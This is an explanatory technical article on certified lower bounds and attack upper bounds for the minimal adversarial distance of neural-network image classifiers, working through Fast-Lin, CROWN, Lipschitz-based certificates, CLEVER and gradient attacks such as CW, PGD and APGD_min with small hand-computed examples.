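# The gap between certified lower bounds and attack upper bounds on minimal adversarial distance

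## The smallest adversarial change and the two numbers that enclose it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network computes a score for each class from a picture's pixel values and answers with the highest-scoring class. Shifting the pixels in the right pattern, by amounts too small to see, can change the network's answer from "cat" to "dog". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the study of such inputs to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade classifiers at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

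Some inputs are misclassified after a tiny change and others only after a large one, so a natural measure of robustness at a single input is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Papers call this the minimal adversarial distance (r*) or the minimum adversarial distortion. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, point out that it is both the least strength an adversary needs and the largest radius that anyone could certify as safe.

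Unfortunately r* is very hard to compute. For networks built from ReLU units (explained below) the problem is NP-complete, so the cost of every known exact method can explode as the network grows. Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours over one input to a network of 300 neurons. What researchers can get more cheaply is a pair of numbers on either side of r*. A proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius gives a certified lower bound, L. A search that turns up an actual adversarial example gives an attack upper bound, U. So

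L ≤ r* ≤ U.

### Norms, margins and the definition of r*

The original input is x₀ and the change is δ, so the altered input is x₀ + δ. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker adds 0.01 to each of 100 pixels, the change has ℓ1 norm 1, ℓ2 norm 0.1 and ℓ∞ norm 0.01. If she instead adds 0.1 to a single pixel, all three norms equal 0.1. The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the first is ten times larger in ℓ1 and ten times smaller in ℓ∞. With only two pixels, the set of all changes up to a given size is a diamond in ℓ1, a disk in ℓ2 and a square in ℓ∞.

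We can therefore interpret a value of r* only if we know the norm. ℓ∞ is the most common choice, and its radii often appear as fractions such as 2/255, which is two steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

Let c be the class that the network assigns to x₀ (assumed correct for now), let j be a rival class, and let f_c and f_j be their scores. The margin against j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), and x is an adversarial example once this margin is zero or less. If the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck, the margins are 2 against dog and 6 against truck. Dog is not necessarily the nearer mistake, because the distance also depends on how fast each margin shrinks as the pixels change. If the truck margin shrinks much faster than the dog margin, it can reach zero at a smaller distance.

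For a chosen rival j, the targeted minimal distance is

r*(j) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f_c(x₀ + δ) − f_j(x₀ + δ) ≤ 0,

and the untargeted distance, plain r*, is the smallest r*(j) over all rivals. With ten classes there are nine targeted values and r* is the least of them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a targeted attack a little more strictly, as one that makes the network actually answer j. That can only raise the targeted values, and their minimum stays the same. Experiments often pick one rival at random for each image, and the distances they report are then at least as large as the untargeted ones, sometimes a good deal larger.

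Numbers from different papers may not be comparable if only some of them limit pixel values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, require the altered input to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. A certificate that ignores these limits is still correct under that rule, because it covers the valid images along with some impossible ones. But if an attack ignores them and produces an image with a pixel at 1.2, the norm of its perturbation may not be an upper bound on the distance to a valid adversarial example.

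### Why each bound errs in one direction only

A limit on how fast the margins can fall gives a certified radius. Suppose someone has proved that, in the region around x₀, the margin against dog can fall by at most 40 per unit of distance and the margin against truck by at most 100. The dog margin starts at 2, so reaching zero takes a move of at least 2/40 = 0.05. The truck margin starts at 6, so reaching zero takes at least 6/100 = 0.06. The smaller quotient, 0.05, is a valid L. Weng and colleagues prove the general version, in which the maximum rate of fall is the Lipschitz constant of the margin.

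Now suppose a better analysis of the same network shows that the margin against dog never falls faster than 16 per unit. Dog is then at least 0.125 away, and the earlier bound of 0.05 was correct but pessimistic. A weak proof can make a model look more fragile than it is, but not more robust. In the extreme, L = 0 is a correct lower bound for every input, but it is useless.

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance U, the nearest one can be no farther away, so U is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. A weak attack may miss a close example and return a distant one, which makes the model look more robust than it is. An attack that finds nothing within a radius ε does not guarantee that the model is safe there, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes.

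An untargeted L is valid only if it covers every rival class, whereas U needs an adversarial example in only one.

CLEVER, the score that Weng and colleagues built on the argument above, estimates the lower bound by sampling gradients near the input to approximate the maximum rate of fall. If the samples miss the steepest point, the quotient comes out too large, possibly larger than r*. CLEVER may well be a good estimate, but it is neither a certified lower bound nor an attack upper bound.

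Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier allows an exact certificate for every input, but the certificate may be tiny because the classifier is fragile. A small L can therefore occur with a robust network that is hard to certify or with a fragile one.

### The gap ratio and its two factors

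The width of the interval, as a factor, is the gap ratio U/L. It splits into two parts:

U/L = (U/r*) × (r*/L).

The ratio U/r* is the factor by which the attack overestimates the minimal distance, and r*/L is the factor by which the certificate underestimates it. Neither can be less than 1. Since r* is usually unknown, we can compute only their product, the gap ratio U/L. A gap ratio of 4 could come from a perfect attack and a certificate four times too small, a perfect certificate and an attack four times too large, or anything in between. From the two bounds alone, we can conclude only that each factor is at most 4.

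Measuring how much the attack and the certificate each contribute to the gap requires solving some cases exactly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) does this for a toy classifier of handwritten digits with two layers of 20 neurons. In ℓ∞, averaged over 100 images with a random target class for each, the paper's fast certificate, Fast-Lin, gave a lower bound of 0.0309, Reluplex gave an exact distance of 0.0777, and a strong attack gave an upper bound of 0.0806. The upper bound is about 2.6 times the lower bound, a factor of 1.04 from the attack multiplied by 2.5 from the certificate, so almost all of the gap came from the certificate. These are ratios of averages, so individual images may differ. The network is also far smaller than useful ones, and the split may not carry over to them.

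### From distances to percentages

Many papers report no distances. They fix one radius ε for all inputs, the perturbation budget, and count. An input counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and a proof covers the whole budget. It counts towards accuracy under attack if the network classifies it correctly and the attack fails to change that within the budget. Between the two lies the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are correct and really have no adversarial example within ε:

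certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The chain follows from applying L ≤ r* ≤ U to each input. The example uses three invented inputs, all correctly classified, and a budget of 0.10.

| Input | L | r* | U | Certified at 0.10 | Truly robust at 0.10 | Survives the attack at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | no | yes | yes |
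| C | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | no | no | yes |

Certified accuracy is 33%, true robust accuracy 67% and accuracy under attack 100%. The proof was too weak to certify B, and the attack missed an adversarial example for C. Without the r* column, we couldn't tell B and C apart, because the budget falls between L and U for both. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "certification gap" for the share of such undecided inputs, which equals accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy.

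This gap depends heavily on the budget. At ε = 0.04, all three inputs are certified and both reported figures are 100%. At ε = 0.25, the attack breaks all three and both figures are 0%. The intervals in the table are the same at both budgets, with gap ratios of 2, 3 and 2. So a small difference between the two percentages may mean that the bounds are tight, or only that few inputs have an interval that contains the chosen ε.

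Inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation count as failures in all three percentages, which is where the convention about c matters. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows a decision is stable, and a confidently wrong decision can be stable too. Such a decision can have a valid L and still contribute nothing to certified accuracy.

In practice, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be far apart. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. One was trained with an objective that includes provable bounds. It kept 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, and the verifier certified 65.08%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a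 range of about three points. The other was trained on adversarial examples alone. It kept 72.41% under the same attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit, and the paper reports its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are too few for a reliable percentage, but even if the zero is accurate, that network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 72.41%, so these figures cannot settle which network is more robust.

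### ReLU networks, and exact and incomplete verifiers

Most work on certificates concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit max(0, z) to the result z, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs the class scores.

As the input ranges over all points within a given radius of x₀, the value z at a particular neuron ranges over some interval from l to u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input through, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function within that region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

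If every neuron were stable, the margin would be linear over the whole region, and a one-line formula would give its minimum. Each unstable neuron can bend the function, and k of them allow up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, each with its own linear piece. Tjeng and colleagues counted the possibly unstable neurons in a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and found about 121 per image on average. Some of these may be stable, because l and u are usually estimates, and a loose estimate can make a stable neuron look unstable. The count also grows with the radius, so the same network can be easy to analyse close to an image and intractable farther out.

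Programs that try to prove robustness at a given radius are either exact (also called complete) or incomplete. An exact verifier eventually either proves that no adversarial example exists within the radius or returns one. It must account for all the on-off patterns, though pruning usually lets it avoid listing them. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a larger set of behaviours that is easier to handle and contains everything the real network can do. If nothing in the relaxation is adversarial, the network is robust at that radius. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the adversarial behaviour may exist only in the relaxation.

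Complete and incomplete verifiers must both be sound, meaning that they never declare an input safe when an adversarial example exists. This guarantees L ≤ r*. A complete verifier can also prove every true robustness claim. In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues note that such a verifier leaves some inputs undecided, just as an incomplete one does. More time would let the complete verifier settle more of them, but it would not help an incomplete verifier that has finished without an answer. Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK* that an attack that never missed an existing adversarial example would itself be a complete verifier, because its failure to find one would prove that none exists.

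Any verifier that works at a fixed radius can also produce a distance by binary search, increasing the radius after a proof and decreasing it after a failure. With an exact verifier, every proof raises L and every counterexample lowers U, so both converge to r*. With an incomplete verifier, a failure yields no counterexample, so U remains the bound found by the attack. The search then ends at roughly the largest radius the verifier can prove, which gives L. Bound propagation, the family of fast incomplete verifiers that includes Fast-Lin and CROWN, computes L this way.

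## How Fast-Lin and CROWN compute a certified lower bound

Within a radius ε, only the unstable ReLUs keep the margin from being a linear function of the pixels. Fast-Lin (Weng et al.) and its generalisation CROWN (Zhang et al.) bound each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Replacing these ReLUs with the lines gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin within the radius. If its smallest value there is positive, no adversarial example exists within ε, so ε is a certified lower bound.

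The steps are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, and a single rival class, against which the margin is

1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The original input is the origin, where the margin is 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can move each of x₁ and x₂ by up to ε. If both ReLUs are on, their sum is 2x₁. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. The sum is therefore at most 2ε, which the attacker reaches by moving x₁ to ε. The smallest possible margin is 1 − 2ε, which reaches 0 at ε = 1/2, so r* is exactly 1/2.

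### The range of a neuron's input

Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives z = w·x + b, which is linear in the pixels. Changing the input by δ changes z by w·δ, which ranges from −ε‖w‖_q to +ε‖w‖_q over all δ with ℓp norm at most ε. Here ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.

With weights (3, −4), an ℓ∞ attacker lowers z the most by moving the first pixel down by ε and the second up by ε, for a drop of 7ε. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input in the direction opposite the weight vector, which lowers z by 5ε. An ℓ1 attacker changes only the pixel whose weight is largest in absolute value, which lowers z by 4ε.

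The bounds on the neuron's input are therefore

l = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q and u = w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖_q,

and in the first layer they are exact. In the small network both neurons have weights of absolute size 1 and 1, so l = −2ε and u = 2ε for each. Both are unstable at every positive radius.

### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u:

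ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any other straight line that stays above the ReLU between l and u is at least as high as this one throughout that interval, so Fast-Lin and CROWN both use this one.

Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU because it never rises above the graph. Fast-Lin sets a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

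Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l = −3 and u = 1. Both methods use the upper line (z + 3)/4. Fast-Lin's lower line is z/4, which is −0.75 at z = −3, although the ReLU is 0 there. CROWN's lower line is 0, which is exact for negative z and too low by 1 at z = 1. The region between the upper and lower lines has area 3 for Fast-Lin and 2 for CROWN. With l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are the same, but CROWN's lower line is z.

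Zhang and colleagues chose their rule to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is (1 − a)u²/2 on the positive side plus al²/2 on the negative side. The total is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 1 when u > |l| and at a = 0 when u < |l|. However, a smaller area does not always give a larger certified radius, which is the real goal.

### Substituting backward from the margin to the pixels

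The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound it from below, each ReLU in the sum must give way to something that makes the sum smaller. A ReLU with a positive weight gives way to its lower line. With a negative weight it gives way to its upper line, because subtracting something too large also makes the result too small. Writing wᵢ for the weights, d for the constant and sᵢ = uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) for the slope of the upper line, this is

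margin ≥ Σ wᵢaᵢzᵢ (over wᵢ ≥ 0) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ) (over wᵢ < 0) + d.

Stable neurons need no lines, because they are already linear.

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs zᵢ of the last hidden layer. Each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substituting and collecting terms gives a weighted sum of those outputs, and each output can again be replaced by its upper or lower line. The sign of the output's collected weight determines which line to use. That weight depends on everything between the neuron and the margin, so the same neuron may need its upper line against one rival class and its lower line against another.

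After the last substitution only pixels remain, and the bound has the form A·x + B. Its smallest value over the ball follows from the dual norm:

margin ≥ A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q.

In the small network both ReLUs have weight −1, so both give way to their upper lines. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε the upper line is z/2 + ε, and

margin ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ε − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − ε = 1 − x₁ − 2ε.

The smallest value, at x₁ = ε, is 1 − 3ε, which is positive for every ε below 1/3. Both methods certify 1/3 because the choice of lower line does not affect this bound. The true distance is 1/2, so the certificate is too small by a factor of 1.5.

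Carrying linear bounds through the network allows terms to cancel, as the two x₂ terms did in that calculation. Using only the range of each neuron, we would know that each ReLU lies between 0 and 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε, which certifies a lower bound of only 1/4.

Starting the substitution from the margin can also give a tighter bound than finding a lower bound on the correct class's score and subtracting an upper bound on the rival's. Suppose the scores are 5x + 1 for the correct class and 5x for the rival. The margin is 1 everywhere, so no change to x can cause an error. But over |x| ≤ ε the separate bounds are 1 − 5ε and 5ε, and their difference is positive only for ε below 0.1. This happens because the correct class's score is lowest at x = −ε, while the rival's is highest at x = ε. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the network's last layer with a single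 row of weights, the correct class's row minus the rival's.

### Repeating the procedure for every layer

Drawing the lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron, and beyond the first layer no simple formula gives them. But a deeper neuron's input has the same form as the margin, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Backward substitution from that neuron therefore gives its l, and swapping the two lines gives its u. The method computes these bounds one layer at a time, starting from the first, with a full pass back to the pixels for each layer. Once every hidden layer has its bounds, the method makes the last pass, from the margin.

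Errors accumulate across layers. Suppose the two neurons of the small network feed into a third, whose input is z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(z₃). At ε = 0.2 the sum of the two ReLUs never exceeds 0.4, so z₃ is at most −0.1, the third neuron is always off, and the margin is exactly 1. Bound propagation only bounds the sum by 3ε = 0.6, which gives u = 0.1. The third neuron is therefore treated as unstable and given an unnecessary upper line, which lowers the proven margin to 0.8. In a deep network, looser l and u in one layer widen the gap between that layer's lines, which loosens the bounds in the next layer.

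Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer bounds as Fast-Lin through the dual of a linear program. Weng and colleagues say the bounds agree because their choice of parallel lines coincides with a particular setting of the dual variables.

### Searching for the largest radius

So far ε has been fixed, and the result is a yes or an "unknown". To find the largest ε that gives a yes, both methods use binary search. They cannot set A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q to zero and solve for ε directly because A and B also change with ε, since the lines depend on l and u, which depend on the radius. Each trial radius requires new bounds for every layer, and Weng and colleagues allow at most 15 trials.

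On the two-neuron network, a search between 0 and 1 would start at 0.5 and fail, because the bound 1 − 3ε is negative there. It would then succeed at 0.25, fail at 0.375, succeed at 0.3125, and converge to 1/3. Each success is a proof for its radius, so stopping the search early gives a smaller L that is still valid.

An untargeted lower bound L must hold against every rival class, which adds little computation because the bounds on the hidden neurons at a given radius do not depend on the rival class.

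In a network with m layers of n neurons, a pass back from layer k multiplies up to k matrices of size n by n. Each product takes on the order of n³ operations, so the whole computation at one radius takes on the order of m²n³, which is polynomial in the network's size. Even for a tiny digit classifier with three layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image on average to find the exact ℓ∞ distance to a random target class, while Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds to find a lower bound.

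Fast-Lin's parallel lines save time because one set of coefficients A serves for both l and u, and only the constants differ. CROWN's lines have different slopes, so it needs two sets. Zhang and colleagues say this makes CROWN take less than twice as long, but in their own timings on two large networks it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin. The slowest of these CROWN certificates took about 22 seconds for one image and one rival class, using a single processor thread on a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

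### Where the two lower lines give different answers

Two margins with one input x, both starting from x = 0, show what the choice of slope can do:

P(x) = 1 + x + ReLU(x − 0.2)

Q(x) = 1 − 2x + ReLU(x − 0.2)

A plain ReLU network can represent x itself with a neuron that is always active, because x = ReLU(x + 10) − 10 for every x above −10. Only the neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.2) can be unstable.

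P falls to zero at x = −1, where the ReLU is off, so r* = 1. Q equals 0.8 − x for x > 0.2, so it reaches zero at x = 0.8 and r* = 0.8. In both, the neuron's input ranges from l = −ε − 0.2 to u = ε − 0.2, so the neuron is unstable when ε > 0.2. Its weight is positive, so the lower line az applies. CROWN sets a = 0 because u is always smaller than |l|, while Fast-Lin sets a = (ε − 0.2)/(2ε).

For P the lower bound is 1 + x + a(x − 0.2), which is smallest at x = −ε, where it equals 1 − ε − a(ε + 0.2). With CROWN's a = 0 this is 1 − ε, so the certified radius is 1, which equals r*. With Fast-Lin's slope the bound reaches zero when 3ε² − 2ε − 0.04 = 0, so the certified radius is about 0.686. Fast-Lin's radius is smaller because its lower line is below zero at x = −ε, where the ReLU's output is zero.

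For Q the lower bound 1 − 2x + a(x − 0.2) is smallest at x = ε, where it equals 1 − 2ε + a(ε − 0.2). The ReLU is now active at the worst input and raises the margin there. CROWN's a = 0 leaves out this contribution and certifies 0.5. Fast-Lin keeps part of it and certifies about 0.557, the positive root of 3ε² − 1.6ε − 0.04 = 0. With a = 1 the lower line equals the ReLU at x = ε, so the bound becomes 0.8 − ε and the certified radius is 0.8, again exactly r*.

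CROWN certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lin on P but a smaller one on Q. Each radius is a valid L, so one could run both methods and keep the larger, but on Q that still gives only 0.557.

No rule that computes the slope a from l and u alone can prove both margins safe at radius 0.6, although both are. The neuron has l = −0.8 and u = 0.4 in both P and Q, so any such rule gives them the same slope. But the bound for P is 0.4 − 0.8a, which is positive only if a is below 0.5, and the bound for Q is −0.2 + 0.4a, which is positive only if a is above 0.5. On the large trained ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN's mean L was still 8% to 28% above Fast-Lin's.

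### Optimising the slopes

The best slope can depend on the margin, so α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, adjusts the slope a of each unstable neuron between 0 and 1 by gradient ascent on the proven bound. Every slope in that range gives a valid lower line, so the result is a certificate wherever the optimisation stops. On Q it would move a from 0 towards 1 and approach the full 0.8.

*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) pursues the same idea. It also proves that if each neuron has one fixed line above and one below, and the bounds for all later neurons use those same lines, then CROWN's closed-form answer is the optimum of the linear program that the lines define. Running a slow solver would therefore not improve the bound, and any improvement with single lines has to come from changing them.

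Lyu and colleagues then drop the requirement that all later neurons share the same lines. Each bound is proved separately, so each proof can use any valid lines. If P and Q were the inputs of two neurons in the next layer, the pass back from P could use a = 0 and the pass from Q could use a = 1 for the same ReLU. Their method, FROWN, optimises the lines separately for each neuron's bounds.

On the two-neuron network, however, better slopes would not raise the certificate above 1/3. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a negative weight, so the bound uses their upper lines, which have no free slope. A larger certificate requires either a tighter relaxation than one that treats each neuron separately or splitting the problem into cases.

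### Other activation functions

CROWN needs only a line above and a line below each activation function between l and u, so it is not limited to ReLU. Zhang and colleagues work out the lines for the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan, which curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If l and u are both positive, the straight line joining the ends of the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point to the right of zero, and the lower line starts at the right end and touches it to the left of zero. A binary search finds each point of contact.

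None of these functions is exactly linear over any interval, so they have no counterpart to a stable ReLU, and every neuron adds some looseness. Computing the bounds took about 20% longer than with CROWN on ReLU networks.

CROWN can also use a curved bound, in which Zhang and colleagues replace the line below the activation function with a parabola and keep the straight line above it. The lower bound on the margin is then a convex function, which gradient descent can minimise reliably. A parabola fits a ReLU more closely than a line does, but it is much harder to substitute through several layers, and in their tests on small networks they used it only for those with two layers.

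### Lipschitz bounds: operator norms, Fast-Lip and CLEVER

Dividing the margin by a proven limit on how fast it changes can also give a certified radius. For changes measured in ℓp, that limit is the largest ℓq norm of the margin's gradient, where ℓq is again the dual of ℓp. Methods of this kind differ in how they obtain the limit.

Operator-norm bounds come from Szegedy and colleagues. The operator norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' norms therefore limits how fast the network's output can change at any input. In ℓ∞, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights. For the two-neuron network, that is 2 for the hidden layer and 2 for the output, so the limit is 4 and the certified radius is 1/4. The norms do not depend on the image, so the bound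 takes almost no computation per image. But it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum factor, and it ignores which neurons are off near the input.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published alongside Fast-Lin, uses that local information. It starts from Fast-Lin's l and u, which determine which neurons are always on, always off or unstable within the chosen radius. It then computes the largest possible partial derivative of the margin for each pixel, assuming the worse state for every unstable neuron. The ℓq norm of these values is an upper bound on the gradient norm throughout the region. Fast-Lip certifies the margin divided by this bound, or the chosen radius if that is smaller, since the bound holds only inside the region.

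In the two-neuron network, the derivative with respect to x₁ has a maximum size of 2, reached when both ReLUs are on. The derivative with respect to x₂ has a maximum size of 1, reached only when exactly one ReLU is on. Fast-Lip adds these maximums to get 3 and certifies 1/3, the same as Fast-Lin. No input reaches both maximums, and the true limit on the sum is 2, which would give exactly 1/2.

The certified radii for the three examples are below, all in ℓ∞.

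| Method | Two-neuron network | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance r* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.333 | 0.686 | 0.557 |
| CROWN | 0.333 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CROWN's lines with the best slope a | 0.333 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fast-Lip | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator norms | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The Lipschitz methods give half the true distance on P, and a sharper limit would not fix this. P changes fastest for x above 0.2, where it is rising, and a gradient's norm is the same whether the function is rising or falling.

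In Weng and colleagues' tests on trained networks, both Lipschitz methods gave much weaker bounds as depth increased. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip's average ℓ∞ radius was more than ten times smaller than Fast-Lin's, and the operator-norm radius was zero to five decimal places. They attribute Fast-Lip's weakness to the last few layers, where most neurons are likely to be unstable and the worst cases accumulate. However, Fast-Lip beat Fast-Lin in ℓ1 on two-layer networks, where the dual norm depends only on the single largest derivative, so no mismatched worst cases are added together. The operator-norm bound also beat Fast-Lin in ℓ2 on a four-layer digit classifier when the target was the least likely class.

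CLEVER uses the same quotient as Fast-Lip, but replaces the proven limit on the gradient norm with an estimate of the largest norm in the region. It gets this estimate by applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the norms of sampled gradients, and it caps the score at the sampling radius.

For the input x = 0 and the margin 1 − 20·ReLU(x − 0.4), r* = 0.45, because the margin is flat up to x = 0.4 and then falls to zero at x = 0.45. If the sampling radius is 0.5, the steep part occupies a tenth of the region, and ten random points all miss it with a probability of about 35%. The estimated rate of change is then zero and the score equals its cap of 0.5, which is larger than r*. More samples would make this unlikely here, but for an image with hundreds of pixels the steep part may be a far smaller share of the region. Fast-Lin and CROWN both certify 0.45 for this margin, because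 their upper line bounds the ReLU at every point between l and u.

CLEVER did better on trained networks than in this example. On the toy digit classifiers for which Reluplex computed the exact distance r*, the average CLEVER score was below r* but closer to it than any of the certificates. The score for an individual image could still have been above r*.

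## How attacks compute an upper bound, and how they overshoot

An attack produces an upper bound by finding one adversarial example and measuring its distance from the original input. Running the altered image through the network confirms the wrong answer, and the norm of its difference from the original gives the distance, so the bound is valid however the attack works. The hard part is finding an example close to the original.

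Nearly all the attacks in the studies that report a gap use gradients. Backpropagation computes how fast the margin changes with each pixel, and the attack repeatedly moves the pixels in a direction that lowers the margin. *AttackBench* (2024) separates fixed-budget attacks, which search for a confident mistake within a given radius, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest mistake. Minimum-norm attacks solve a harder problem because they must cross the decision boundary while keeping the change small.

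### CW and EAD: a penalty and a trade-off constant

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, usually called CW, combines the two goals in one sum. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(m(x₀ + δ), 0),

where m is the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest other score. The second term is a penalty for not yet having fooled the network. It drops to zero once the target class wins, and from there on only the size of the change counts.

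The constant λ weights the penalty against the size term. If λ is too small, the sum is lowest at an almost unchanged image that still incurs the penalty, so the attack finds no adversarial example. If λ is very large, the penalty outweighs the size term and the attack may end far from x₀. CW therefore repeats the optimisation for several values of λ, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest adversarial example from all the runs. It also writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

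The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient would reduce that pixel's change while the changes to other pixels could still grow. CW's ℓ∞ version instead penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold each time no pixel exceeds it.

For ℓ1, Weng and colleagues used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a multiple of ‖δ‖₁ to the sum that CW minimizes. After each gradient step, EAD shrinks the change to every pixel by a small fixed amount and sets any smaller change to zero, so the resulting perturbation changes few pixels.

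Weng and colleagues compare Fast-Lin with upper bounds from 3,000 iterations of CW in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and 2,000 iterations of EAD in ℓ1.

### PGD with a search on the radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack. It starts at the original image or at a random point within radius ε of it, and takes a step that lowers the margin. In ℓ∞, the step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which in ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. PGD then repeats this process.

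*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gets a distance from PGD by running it at a series of radii. The search reduces the radius after PGD succeeds and increases it after PGD fails, stopping when the radius changes by less than 0.00001. The smallest radius at which PGD succeeded is U.

PGD can fail to find an adversarial example at a radius where one exists, so its failure, unlike a verifier's proof, doesn't rule one out. A bisection still tries only larger radii after a failure, so a single unlucky failure can keep the upper bound U too high for the rest of the search.

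Weng and colleagues found that CW's ℓ∞ attack usually found adversarial examples at smaller distances than PGD did. Gap ratios computed with PGD may therefore be somewhat larger than those computed with CW on the same networks.

### A minimum-norm attack from 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents APGD_min, an attack that adapts Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD_min keeps a separate radius for each image and adjusts it within a single run, so it doesn't need the outer search.

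The attack sets its starting radius to the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. If a step lands on an adversarial example, the radius shrinks towards the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far; otherwise, it grows. These adjustments get smaller as the run goes on, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and resumes from the best adversarial example it has found.

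The rule for the radius comes from an earlier attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). The version in *HO-FMN* (2024) multiplies the radius by 1 − γ after a success and by 1 + γ after a failure, where γ varies between iterations. A run of APGD_min takes 500 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Scionis and colleagues count this as 1,000 queries.

### A gradient that leads away from the nearest boundary

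All of these attacks look only at the slope where they currently stand. Take a network with a single input x and the margin

1 − 0.5x − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.2),

with the original input at x = 0. There the ReLU is off, the margin is 1 and its slope is −0.5, so the attack moves right. The ReLU stays off all the way, and the margin reaches zero at x = 2.

To the left, the margin first rises to 1.1 at x = −0.2. The ReLU then switches on, and the margin becomes 2 + 4.5x, which falls to zero at x = −4/9. The true minimal distance is therefore 4/9, about 0.44, and an attack that returns U = 2 overshoots by a factor of 4.5.

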